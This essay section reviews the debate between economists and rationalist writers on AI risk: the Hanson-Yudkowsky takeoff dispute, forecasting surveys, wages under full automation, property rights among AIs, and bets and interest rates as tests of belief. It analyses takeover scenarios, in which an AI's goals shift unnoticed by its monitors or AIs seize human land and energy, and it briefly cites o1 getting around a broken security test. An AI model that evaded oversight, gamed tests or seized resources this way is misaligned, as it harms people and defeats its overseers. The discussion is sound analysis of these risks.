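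Yudkowsky tried to supply part of what Cowen wanted. His 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats an AI's growth as the return on thinking that the AI reinvests in improving itself. It proposes steps toward a formal theory but calls the subject an open problem. The report grew out of his long argument with Hanson, which is still the most detailed dispute between an economist and a Rationalist writer about how a catastrophe would happen.

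### Hanson and Yudkowsky on sudden takeoff

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated on Overcoming Bias whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". They debated again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm. Yudkowsky argued that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had, and Hanson disagreed.

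Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools that help it make better tools and keeps them all to itself until it can suddenly take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation is that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

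Hanson then looked at the three times the world's growth rate jumped, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Humans displaced their closest rivals. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking new land, and the other half from neighbors copying them. Edinburgh gained some advantage from industrializing early but didn't conquer anyone. Hanson thinks the advantage of being early shrank because information leaked more easily each time. He therefore expected many organizations to build AI out of shared parts, with none of them far ahead for long.

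Yudkowsky thought this history was the wrong guide. Evolution improved animals, and people improved their tools, but neither process did much to improve itself. He thought an AI that could rewrite its own code would be different. A weak AI would gain nothing from this, just as a chimpanzee would gain nothing from the ability to redesign its brain, but past some critical point each improvement would make the AI better at finding the next one. He saw no sign that the evolutionary steps from apes to humans had become progressively harder, and he thought human reasoning had so many obvious flaws that much better reasoning must be possible. He pictured a small team having a few deep insights and then working on "a brain in a box in a basement."

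Hanson objected that the economy already has many things that help improve one another, and that this usually produces steady exponential growth. He also denied that visible flaws are easy to fix. He said he can tell that a car's bumper is too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. Hanson described the scenario as growth by some twenty orders of magnitude within about a week. Yudkowsky said this was wrong. He expected the AI to take years to reach the critical point, and a takeoff lasting two years would still have been fast enough for his argument.

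Even so, Hanson told the Jane Street audience that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right and that somebody ought to be working on the problem. CSPI's *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* lists his posts on the subject from 2009 to 2022. In his 2023 essay for Quillette, he put the probability of the scenario at "much less than one percent" because it needs so many unusual things to happen together. A single very large advance must improve abilities broadly, and one project must keep it secret for a long time. The AI must become an agent with goals, those goals must change radically as it grows, and its owners must fail to notice despite heavy testing and monitoring.

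The result depends heavily on the probabilities assigned to these six conditions. If each has a one-in-three chance given the ones before it, the combined probability is about 0.14 percent, but at 80 percent each it is 26 percent. The conditions also make one another more likely, since an AI that improved very suddenly would give its owners less time to notice anything. Some aren't necessary, since an AI whose goals were wrong from the start would not need them to change.

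Hanson's estimate is low even though he expects dramatic economic change. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a LessWrong post, quotes his view that the world economy will probably go through a transition within the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months instead of every fifteen years. The post's author sees no reason to be more than 90 percent sure that AI will advance at a survivable pace. Hanson replied that his critic called historical trends arbitrary but offered no other basis for estimating rates, and that logical possibility alone can't support so many unlikely assumptions. He's right that possibility isn't enough, but his trends rest on three past transitions, a very small sample for a figure below 1 percent.

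### How the predictions have done

Neither man made many dated predictions, but they disagreed about what AI projects would look like, and much of that disagreement can now be checked.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds advanced AI? | Many competing organizations | A small team | Several large companies with comparable models |
| How much must it take in? | A vast stock of human knowledge | Less data than a person needs | Far more text than a person could read |
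| How does it learn? | Raw data and the right design won't be enough | By general learning, without hand-entered facts | Mostly by general learning from text |
| Do rivals share advances? | Yes, through leaks and common standards | Very little | They share many methods but guard their best models |
| Does one system race far ahead once it can improve itself? | Very unlikely | Likely | Unknown |

Hanson predicted the structure of the industry better. No small team has built a frontier model in a basement, and the companies that build them depend on outside suppliers for chips, electricity and data. They also copy one another. The basic design behind today's language models came from a 2017 paper by Google researchers, and rival companies built on it. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky had supported his side by saying that AI projects tended to write their own code and borrowed little from each other,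 but that evidence is much weaker now.

Yudkowsky was more accurate than Hanson about how AI would learn. Hanson was fond of Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts into a database by hand. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture, but language models are much closer to that approach than to Cyc. Hanson could fairly answer that human writing isn't raw data, because it contains the accumulated knowledge he said AI would need. Still, he expected people to do far more of the work of organizing that knowledge.

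Yudkowsky has since admitted that deep learning, the method behind current AI, scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than his 2008 position suggested. This doesn't reassure him, because he takes it to mean that reality can be more extreme than he had assumed. He is most confident about takeoff for systems well above the level of John von Neumann, one of the best mathematicians of the last century, and less sure about systems below it. Slow progress up to that level would therefore be only weak evidence against his view, and nobody can test his strongest claim until a system exceeds it by a wide margin.

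The rest of their central disagreement is also unresolved. AI companies already use their models to write software, including software for building later models, so some self-improvement is happening. But people still set the research priorities, and new data centers take a long time to build. Nobody knows whether removing these limits would produce an explosion or just somewhat faster growth. It's also unclear whether much more capable systems will behave as well as today's do in tests. Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every few months is untested too.

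Hanson is ahead on points, I would say if forced to keep score, but mostly for describing the approach to the dangerous period.

### When earlier warnings were wrong

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander disputes the seemingly reasonable view that we can discount the next warning about an AI model because nothing terrible followed the earlier ones. He imagines a patient taking an experimental drug. The doctor warns that the dose might not be safe, but the patient takes it and feels fine. The same thing happens at two higher doses, so the patient decides that the doctor is always wrong and prepares to take far more. But nearly any drug is dangerous at some dose, and the safe doses have shown only that the limit is higher.

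The AI version uses the amount of computation that goes into training a model. People worried about models trained with 10^23 operations, then 10^24, then 10^25. Even if all of these models were safe, that doesn't show that the next one will be.

Alexander is right about the doctor, but the doctor knows that drugs in general have a dangerous dose, whereas people disagree about whether AI has a dangerous level at all. One reader asked how many doses the patient must survive before the doctor should admit that the drug is harmless. Without an answer, a person could keep warning forever.

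You can use probability theory to work out how much a quiet period should lower your estimate, but you need a starting estimate. Another reader supposed that you are 99 percent sure something will happen on one of the next 1,000 days, each equally likely. One quiet day should barely change your estimate, but after 990 quiet days it should be about 50 percent.

Someone with an economist's prior might see a 10 percent chance that one of the next ten jumps in computing power will be disastrous, with each jump equally likely to be the one. After nine safe jumps, the chance that a disaster lies ahead has fallen from 10 percent to about 1.1 percent. But the chance that the next jump will be disastrous has risen slightly, from 1 percent to 1.1 percent. So the skeptic is right that false alarms should reduce the total worry, but Alexander is also right that they're no reason to be careless about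 the next jump.

The content of the warnings also matters. Someone who predicted that a particular model would cause a disaster should lose credibility if it didn't. A commenter defending Alexander says that skeptics often turn "AI will be worrying at some point" into "AI is worrying now," which is a different claim. That may be true, but a warning with no level or date can't be proven wrong, so it can't earn its author any credibility either.

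Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has written on the economics of existential risk, used the argument from track records against Cowen. In For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, he says that Cowen had also thought recent AI progress was impossible to predict, and that the people who did predict it are the same ones who worry about controlling AI. Their record deserves some weight, but being right about how quickly AI improves doesn't make someone right about whether it will act against people. Several of the people he has in mind also run AI companies, which benefit when the public thinks their product is powerful.

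### What surveys show

The economists in this debate chose to write about AI in public, so they may not be typical of their profession. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent comparison, based on a survey of 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

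The researchers described possible worlds in 2030 and asked how likely each was to match reality most closely. In the "moderate" world, AI can finish coding tasks that take a person five days and can partly run a research laboratory. In the "rapid" world, AI does the work of a competent chief executive, and robots do almost all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Economists put the combined probability of these two worlds at 61 percent, AI specialists at 62, superforecasters at 55 and the public at 59, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. Economists gave the rapid world alone a 14 percent probability.

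The groups were just as close on growth. According to the abstract of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, somewhat above the usual official and private forecasts. Economists do appear to think growth responds slowly to technology. Even when told to assume the rapid scenario, they gave a median forecast of only 3.5 percent growth in 2050, with a range from 1 to 7 percent. They cited slow adoption, an aging population, and shortages of energy and chips. But AI specialists also gave 2.5 percent as their overall median forecast, so this caution does not seem peculiar to economists.

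So these data don't show that respondents' discipline affects how much AI progress or growth they expect, at least at the median. The samples are fairly small, and the institute deliberately recruited economists who study AI or technological change, and they may be more impressed by AI than their colleagues. Thinking Aides' *Groupthink*, a mostly respectful critique, says the scenarios were too optimistic, which could have pulled every group's answers in the same direction.

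The study covered growth, jobs and wealth, and didn't compare the groups' estimates of extinction. For that, people still cite the institute's tournament from 2022, before ChatGPT. The median AI specialist there gave about a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 0.4 percent. This gap is large, but it is between specialists and good general forecasters, so it isn't evidence about economists as a group. Economists may well think extinction is less likely than AI specialists do, but that claim is based on the views of a handful of prominent individuals.

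### Economists who are more worried

Some economists in the 2026 survey mentioned existential risk from AI when explaining their growth forecasts. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, takes the risk seriously enough to have modeled it against the benefits of growth. Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, a co-author of the survey, have modeled how faster growth might raise or lower existential risk. These models assume that technology can be dangerous rather than deriving the danger from how AI works, so they don't meet Cowen's demand. But they show that a person can think like an economist without treating the risk as negligible.

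Many more economists worry about jobs. Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026) notes that economists have largely doubted that AI will have much effect on employment. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes a press report saying that most economists still see little evidence of disruption but are starting to think it could come soon and to fear that policymakers aren't ready.

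Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, is one of the more worried economists. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), he calls AI both exciting and dangerous, but the danger he discusses is that companies will use it mainly to replace workers. He says past automation came with new kinds of work for people to move into, and wages could fall if AI automates existing work without enough new work to go with it. Tyler Cowen, the host, replied that labor's share of American income has slipped only from 62 to 60 percent, after adjusting for pay in company shares, which is "hardly a tragedy."

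## Whether advanced AI would trade with people or displace them

Acemoglu and Cowen were discussing AI that takes over some kinds of work. Economists answer the harder case, in which AI is better than people at everything, by appealing to comparative advantage. This is the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The best-known application to AI is *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which Smith (2024) published on Noahpinion in March and reposted two years later.

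### One person and one AI

Suppose a person can make 2 meals or 1 engineering design in an hour, while an AI can make 20 meals or 40 designs. The AI is ten times as fast at meals and forty times as fast at designs. But in the time the AI takes to make a meal, it could make 2 designs, while the person could make only half a design in the time she takes to make one. Economists call this forgone output the opportunity cost. The person's is lower for meals, so meals are her comparative advantage.

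A person and an AI each work ten hours a day. Working alone, the person spends six hours on meals and four on designs, and the AI spends five hours on each.

| | Meals | Designs |
|---|---|---|
| Person without trade | 12 | 4 |
| AI without trade | 100 | 200 |
| Person with trade | 12 | 8 |
| AI with trade | 100 | 208 |

With trade, the person spends all ten hours making 20 meals and trades 8 of them to the AI for 8 designs. The AI then needs to make only 92 meals itself, which takes 4.6 hours. In the remaining time it makes 216 designs and gives her 8 of them. Both end up with more designs and as many meals as before. Any exchange rate between half a design and 2 designs per meal would leave both better off.

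An AI would buy meals from someone worse at making them because its time is limited. Smith's example is a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but earns more by making deals. For AI, he says, the limit is computing power. In his illustration, a gigaflop can produce $1,000 of value in a medical appointment or $2,000 in electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 of value in the same appointment, but she should still see the patient because the computing power produces more value in engineering. Smith adds that in a society made very rich by AI, people might happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment or $300 for a haircut.

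### When AI capacity is cheap

The doctor's job depends on the price of computing. If a gigaflop rents for less than $800, a patient who needs one appointment gets more than $200 of net value from the AI, so the patient would choose it even over a human doctor who worked for free. The doctor would still have a comparative advantage in some job, but perhaps not in medicine.

Technologists often tell Smith that computing will become almost free. He answers that no amount of abundance matters, because a richer society wants more from AI, which keeps raising the opportunity cost of using it for lesser tasks. His argument holds while the supply of AI is fixed. But if companies can always build more AI at a known cost, they respond to higher demand by building more, and competition keeps the price near that cost.

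In the example with meals and designs, suppose anyone can rent the AI for $10 an hour. It makes 20 meals an hour, so a meal costs 50 cents, and a person who makes 2 meals an hour can't earn more than $1 an hour. That dollar still buys the 2 meals she could have made herself, or 4 designs when she could have made only 1. Cheap AI therefore doesn't make her starve, as long as meals require only labor.

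Now suppose each meal also needs a plot of land for a day. AI companies want the same land for solar panels and data centers, and they bid the rent up to $4.50 a plot. A meal then costs $5. The person's labor is still worth $1 an hour, because an AI would do the same work for that price, so ten hours of work buys 2 meals. If she needs 3 meals a day, her wage is below subsistence. She can't go back to feeding herself either, because she would have to rent the land.

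If she owned 20 plots, though, she would collect $90 a day in rent, enough for 18 meals, without working at all.

Comparative advantage guarantees that a voluntary trade leaves both parties better off than refusing it would, but either could still earn less than last year or too little to live on. The argument also assumes that people keep what they own. The AI gained 8 designs a day by trading with her, but it might gain far more by taking her land.

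In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) makes the argument about scarce land with a standard formula for an economy's output, Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where A is the level of technology, L is labor, K is capital such as factories and railroads, W is land, and the exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. An AI that can do every job counts as more labor.

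How far wages fall depends on what else grows. Suppose labor's exponent is 0.6, capital's is 0.3 and land's is 0.1. If AI multiplies the labor supply by 1,000 before anyone builds more factories, wages fall by about 94 percent. If the number of factories also grows 1,000-fold, wages fall by only half, and technology that doubled productivity would restore them.

Barnett thinks technology could keep wages up for many years, but not forever, because productivity growth can't continue indefinitely. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, scarce land and energy push wages down. In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence, because workers died and labor became scarce. AIs that replaced those workers would remove that floor, and wages could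 fall to the cost of running an AI.

He guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Physical limits thousands of years away can't support the 20-year figure. That figure depends on AIs multiplying far too fast for factories and technology to keep up, which is possible but hard to forecast.

Some of the dispute is about wording. In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) defends the claim that human labor won't become worthless, and notes that Mowshowitz and Barnett accept this but think labor may be worth less than people need to live on.

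### How much Smith concedes

Smith accepts more of this argument than his headline suggests. He says horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed city land for stables and people to look after them. After cars arrived, owners could use that land and labor more profitably, so they sent the horses to slaughter. Smith thinks people could lose a similar competition with AI for energy.

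Steve Newman called Smith's argument "bunk" in his newsletter post *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, then pressed him on the argument by email in March 2024. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Newman asks why anyone interested only in wealth would feed human workers when the same resources could build more chip factories. Smith had cited Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Newman suggested that companies could keep building the previous generation of factories, and Smith agreed. Rock's Law may therefore slow the growth of computing without stopping it, which makes it a weak protection for wages.

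They then agreed that three things could protect people: a natural limit on AI, government limits on the energy data centers use, or government redistribution of wealth, for instance by nationalizing natural resources and paying everyone a dividend. If none of these happened, and AI could do everything people can, a large part of the population could become destitute.

In the preface to his 2026 repost, Smith says readers could take the essay as advocating some limit on data centers, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. That would be an odd position for an optimist, because a lasting limit on the land and energy available to AI would restrict the industry more than a rule requiring companies to test their models.

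Smith expects governments to step in if human lives are at stake, because societies "seem not to allow" a few owners to take everything while others die. But he also says that growing cash crops is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. India had a government then, though the people who starved had no say in it.

He also recommends an economic model by Korinek and Suh in which human workers stay valuable until machines take over the last task, when wages fall sharply, though not to zero. If the model is right, high wages during the transition wouldn't show that wages will stay high afterward.

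Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, argued with Smith about jobs in December 2025. In the introduction to their second conversation, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Shapira recalls asking whether people should still expect plentiful, well-paid jobs alongside a vastly superhuman AI. Smith said they should, and Shapira disagreed. This summary makes Smith's answer sound firmer than it was in his emails to Newman, where it depended on limits to AI.

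Shapira gives a fuller version of his objection in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*. He says less able people share in economic growth because their work still has market value and because more able people care what happens to them. Horses dropped out of the growing economy when people stopped needing them for transport. AI could remove the first reason for humans, and their share in growth would then depend on the second.

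### Surviving without a wage

People can survive even if they can't live on their wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse but leave most people much better off, because people also have other income, such as returns on investments. They have an interest in saying so, since their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs. But their two predictions don't contradict each other, as the landowner in the example shows.

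Even if people keep their jobs and earn high wages, AI could still be used to kill them. When Smith raised his P(doom) in 2026, his main fear was that somebody would use AI to make a deadly virus. He still thought a superintelligence was unlikely to kill people on its own initiative, because it would have "so little reason" to do so.

In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 Overcoming Bias post, Hanson argues that people could survive among advanced AI without relying on wages. He compares a future full of very capable robots to a country where one might retire. A retiree has few skills to sell, and she wants low prices and locals who obey the law and leave her property alone, whether or not they share her values. Hanson says that if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they apply to people, people could live comfortably on their "retirement income", however strange the robots'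 world is.

The argument depends on AIs and people being subject to the same law. AIs that trade and invest would need secure property and enforceable contracts. If one group of AIs could freely seize human property, other AIs would have reason to worry that it might seize theirs too. Hanson told Shapira that one of the biggest risks is giving AIs separate legal, financial and political systems. He wants "shared mixed up systems" because he thinks AIs that share institutions with people are more likely to feel tied to those people, and so less likely to try to kill them.

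People would also need to own assets. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that modest savings today could keep many of our descendants alive if property rights are secure later, because interest rates have long been high and wages are now well above subsistence. This works only for people who can save, and whose savings grow at least as fast as the price of food and land.

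The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in AXRP's *44* (2025), an episode of an AI safety podcast, that letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue people would reduce the risk that they attack humanity. An AI with property would have something to lose in a war. But Smith's argument about jobs assumes that humans own the AIs and receive all the profits, and he lists AI ownership among his worries. AIs with their own money could also bid against people for land and energy. So Salib's proposal might reduce the risk of attack but make it harder for people to live on their wages.

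### Sunlight and stolen land

A simpler reassurance, popular among people who want AI development to go faster, is that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky (2024) argues against this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and would have to give up about 0.000000045 percent of its energy to leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be about $77, and Yudkowsky says Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it.

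Yudkowsky accepts comparative advantage and gives an example in which two countries both save labor by trading hotdogs for buns. But he objects that the argument assumes everyone will still be around to work. Europeans could trade with Native Americans, but the land was sometimes worth more to them than the trade. Likewise, to keep their sunlight through trade, people would have to produce more from it than a superintelligence could, and he sees no reason why they would. He compares this to trying to sell Bernard Arnault a cookie for $77, which works only if Arnault can't get one for less elsewhere.

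He also has to explain why an AI would want all of the sunlight. His simplest answer is that companies make more money from AIs that try hard, so they will replace any AI that settles for a little. He cites OpenAI's o1, which got around a broken computer-security test by finding another way to reach the answer. This shows that a model can persist at a task it was given, but it's weak evidence that a future AI would want unlimited energy.

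The comparison with Arnault is a good reply to the argument from the size of the solar system, but it doesn't settle the argument with Hanson. Arnault won't give strangers $77, but he doesn't take $77 from them either, because it's illegal and would be more trouble than the money is worth. If people own the sunlight that falls on Earth and AIs respect that ownership, people don't need a gift from the AIs. Even an AI that cared nothing for humans might leave them alone if taking their property would start a damaging fight with other AIs.

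Shapira replied that a strong faction can decide whom the law protects. He asked Hanson about his grandfather's family, who were Jews in Poland. Hanson conceded that laws can change suddenly, and said that anyone planning to retire somewhere should estimate how well the rule of law will hold there over the long term. Shapira answered that AIs would run the whole world, so people would have no other country to escape to.

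This objection has strong historical support. American courts enforced property rights among settlers while the government broke treaties with Native American nations. The settlers' need for property law among themselves didn't lead them to apply it equally to everyone. AIs could likewise deny humans equal property rights, and "human" is an easy category to define. Integrating AIs into human institutions might make people harder to exclude, but if AIs no longer needed anything from humans, they could set up new institutions without them.

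### What each side would have to give up

Smith would have to give up his optimism about jobs if AI could do everything people can, companies could keep adding computing power until land and energy ran short, and governments neither limited that growth nor shared the proceeds. He has already agreed to nearly all of this. Shapira's answer assumes that no limit on AI capacity will be tight enough to leave room for human workers. If governments enforced such a limit, he would have to give up the claim that superhuman ability is enough to end well-paid work.

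Hanson's argument can hold even if well-paid work doesn't last, but it requires AIs to stay divided and to depend on laws that also protect people. If AIs could easily agree to protect one another's property and take everyone else's, he would have to give up the claim that their need for law makes humans safe. Yudkowsky's argument requires AIs that don't care about people and can easily take their property. If rival AIs or shared institutions made that hard, he could no longer infer human extinction from AIs' indifference alone. Shapira thinks the argument with Hanson about law is really about how far AIs will surpass humans, which brings it back to the takeoff debate.

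Even if Hanson is right about the law, some people could still die. In the example with land at $4.50 a plot, nobody steals anything and every trade is voluntary, but a person who owns no land and gets no help can afford only 2 of the 3 meals she needs.

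## Market prices and bets as tests of belief

In a future like Hanson's, people live on what they own. Cowen thinks what people own today also shows what they believe. He says anyone who really expects an AI catastrophe should hold some investment that follows from that belief, and he finds that very few do.

### Cowen's challenge

Cowen posted an early form of the challenge, *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, on Marginal Revolution in October 2024, after an informal debate with people worried about AI at a conference in Berkeley. He often asks such people whether they are short the market, meaning they hold positions that gain when prices fall, and many reply that nobody can short the apocalypse. He answers that they could profit from the signs of trouble that come first and send the money to Somalia to relieve suffering for a few years before the world ends.

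Cowen renewed the challenge in August 2026 with a specific trade. The science writer Tom Chivers had said that shorting would be a terrible idea because he mostly expects AI to boost the economy enormously, and that it would be pointless in the unlikely case where AI kills everyone. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen replies that people like Chivers can keep their ordinary investments and spend "5k or 10k a year" on put options that are well out of the money. If they turn out to be wrong, they can treat the cost as insurance they didn't need.

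A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price until a fixed date. It is out of the money when that price is below the current market price. Suppose a stock index stands at 100 and a one-year put at 70 costs 50 cents. If the index stays above 70, the buyer loses her 50 cents. If it falls to 40, the put is worth $30, sixty times what she paid, so $10,000 of puts would bring in $600,000.

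At that (invented) price, the buyer breaks even if the chance of such a crash is 1 in 60 each year, or about 1.7 percent. Suppose the true chance from ordinary causes is 1 percent, and sellers charge extra because a crash would hurt them too. Suppose also that a buyer puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent over the next 20 years, and thinks half of the possible catastrophes would crash the market in time for her to collect. That adds 0.25 percentage points a year, which brings her total to 1.25 percent. She still expects to lose money on the puts, so she can decline them without doubting her estimate. Someone who puts the chance of an AI crash at 2 percent a year would expect to make money on them, and so can't give the same reason for declining.

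It also matters whether a catastrophe would give any warning. Cowen says that many bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, pass through a stage of great alarm in which investors could cash in their puts. That seems right for the case that worries Smith most, someone using AI to make a deadly virus. American stocks fell by about a third in five weeks in early 2020, and Covid was far less lethal than the virus Smith has in mind. But if a single AI suddenly took over and killed everyone, as Yudkowsky once expected, no one would be left to pay out on a put or collect the money.

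Cowen argues against people who expect the end to surprise investors. If markets won't fall even partly in advance, he says, then nothing that happens before the end will persuade any more investors. These people are therefore predicting that their own ideas will never spread, which he takes as a sign that the ideas are weak.

Using stock prices to test whether investors fear AI assumes that a worried investor will sell her stocks, but she may have no reason to. Suppose she comes to believe that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and will otherwise double corporate profits. If everyone dies, her stocks are worthless, but so is the cash she would have held instead. She should therefore invest for the case where people survive, in which stocks do very well. So worry could spread among investors while prices went up.

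### Why worried people own Nvidia

Yglesias answered Cowen in September 2026 by describing the mostly bullish investment advice he has had from people worried about AI safety. He profited from their advice to buy Nvidia but didn't follow their advice to get a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in stock. Some recommend large positions in out-of-the-money call options on index funds, which pay off only if the market rises a lot. He says their policy proposals follow from the risk of extinction, but their investments follow mainly from the belief that AI will be extremely powerful. He finds it "a little embarrassing" that their view isn't easier to tell apart from optimism.

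Cowen had dealt with part of this a month earlier. He thinks long positions are easy bets, because a person can be totally wrong about AI and still earn a normal return on them. In his view, short positions are what "reveal your true soul." This reply works for Nvidia shares or an index fund, but not for the call options, which expire worthless in an ordinary year. People who buy those options are betting on very rapid AI progress. Cowen could still say that the buyers' profits would not be evidence of danger, since an optimist would earn just as much from the same trade.

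Shapira has tried to show that stock prices are compatible with his pessimism. On a podcast with the author Robert Wright in autumn 2026, he answered Cowen with a "doomer DCF" (Shapira 2026). A DCF, or discounted cash flow calculation, values a company by adding up its future profits and counting later ones for less. Shapira concluded that stocks should cost about 20 times the coming year's profits, which is about their actual price.

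Investors with very different beliefs about the chance of extinction can be willing to pay the same price for stocks. In the simplest model, the price divided by next year's profit equals 1 / (required return + yearly chance of extinction − profit growth). If investors require an 8 percent return and expect profits to grow by 3 percent a year with no chance of extinction, the ratio is 1/0.05, or 20. If they require the same return but expect 8 percent growth and a 5 percent chance of extinction each year, or about 40 percent within ten years, the ratio is also 20.

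Even an investor who is sure that prices are wrong may not be able to wait for them to change. Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* points out that a bet needs a market, a clear way to settle it, and a way to cope with price movements in the meantime, especially for a short position. Someone who buys one-year puts has to pay again every year until the crash comes. Professional traders' clients may also withdraw their money after a bad quarter. Cowen reported in The Free Press that Situational Awareness, an AI-focused hedge fund, lost $35 billion in two weeks of July 2026. He didn't find this especially worrying for AI, but few funds could survive many such losses while waiting for a prediction about 2040 to come true.

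Cowen answers this kind of complaint by saying that if markets are bad at pricing long-term risk, people who understand the risk have "all the more reason" to buy puts. He would be right if they could buy twenty-year puts cheaply. With puts that last a year or two, they also have to be right about the timing.

### What interest rates would show

The young economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had already proposed a test that doesn't depend on a crash. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), published on January 10, they argued that long-term interest rates would be high if investors expected AI to transform the world soon. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. Cowen, who calls all three economists favorite thinkers, promoted the essay that month in *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023) on Marginal Revolution.

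The argument rests on a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the interest rate after inflation:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + annual extinction hazard + curvature × consumption growth

Impatience is how much people prefer to have things sooner, all else being equal. The extinction hazard is the chance that everyone dies in a given year. Curvature measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With a curvature of 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

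If impatience is 1 percent, curvature is 1 and consumption grows 1 percent a year, the real rate with no extinction risk is 2 percent, roughly what rich countries have seen. A 3 percent chance of extinction each year raises the rate to 5 percent, because lenders want about 3 points more to make up for the chance that they won't live to be repaid. Faster growth also raises the rate, because people who expect to be much richer in ten years want to spend some of that wealth now, so they save less and borrow more. If AI raised growth to 30 percent a year, the formula would give a real rate of 31 percent without the extinction risk.

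Good and bad AI outcomes both push interest rates up, so the economists prefer bonds to stocks as a test. They explain in the academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), that stock prices could rise or fall. Extinction would make shares worthless, and faster growth would raise profits but also the interest rate investors use to discount them. A government might seize the profits, or they might go to a company that isn't publicly traded.

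When the essay came out, real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. The essay concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it.

They also checked whether real rates follow expected growth. They measured real rates using yields on inflation-linked bonds and, for a larger sample, ordinary bond yields minus professional inflation forecasts, which covered 89 countries. On average, when forecasters raised their growth expectations by one percentage point, the real rate rose by about half a point. But growth expectations accounted for at most a tenth of the changes in real rates, so other factors matter more in normal times.

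On the risk of death, Chow and colleagues rely on studies of people who learned something new about how long they were likely to live. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who found out early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which usually kills in middle age, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, though Chow and colleagues grant that the effect need not show up in interest rates across a whole economy.

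### How much worry a bond can hide

The real rate of 31 percent applies if everybody is certain of the AI boom. If investors are less certain, the same assumptions give much lower rates. In the table below, "boom" means 30 percent growth starting in twenty years.

| What investors believe about the next 30 years | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| No boom and no extinction | 2.0% |
| 10% chance of a boom | 2.3% |
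| 10% chance of extinction | 2.4% |
| 33% chance of extinction | 3.3% |
| 50% chance of a boom | 4.1% |
| 85% chance of extinction | 8.3% |
| Certain boom | 11.7% |

A lender who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction still expects to be repaid in the other 90 percent of cases. The risk therefore takes only a tenth off the value of a 30-year bond, or about a third of a percentage point a year. A 10 percent chance of a boom has nearly the same effect, because at worst it makes the repayment worthless to the lender in one case out of ten.

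Low interest rates are good evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive economic growth or a catastrophe. But they don't show whether investors put the risk of extinction at zero or at 10 percent, and most of the policy debate is over risks of about that size.

Real interest rates are also no longer so low. The American 10-year real rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. In November 2025, the Treasury sold 10-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 1.843 percent, according to Tipswatch's *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand* (2025). By July 2026, the yield was 2.438 percent, the highest at an auction of these bonds since October 2008, as Enna (2026) reports in *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%*. The real yield on the 30-year bond rose from 2.473 percent in February to 2.973 percent on August 20, its highest since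 2001.

AI doesn't explain all of this. In *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026), the financial journalist Enna mostly blames the inflation shock from the war in Iran, along with heavier borrowing by governments and companies. Some of that corporate borrowing presumably pays for data centers, but he doesn't say how much.

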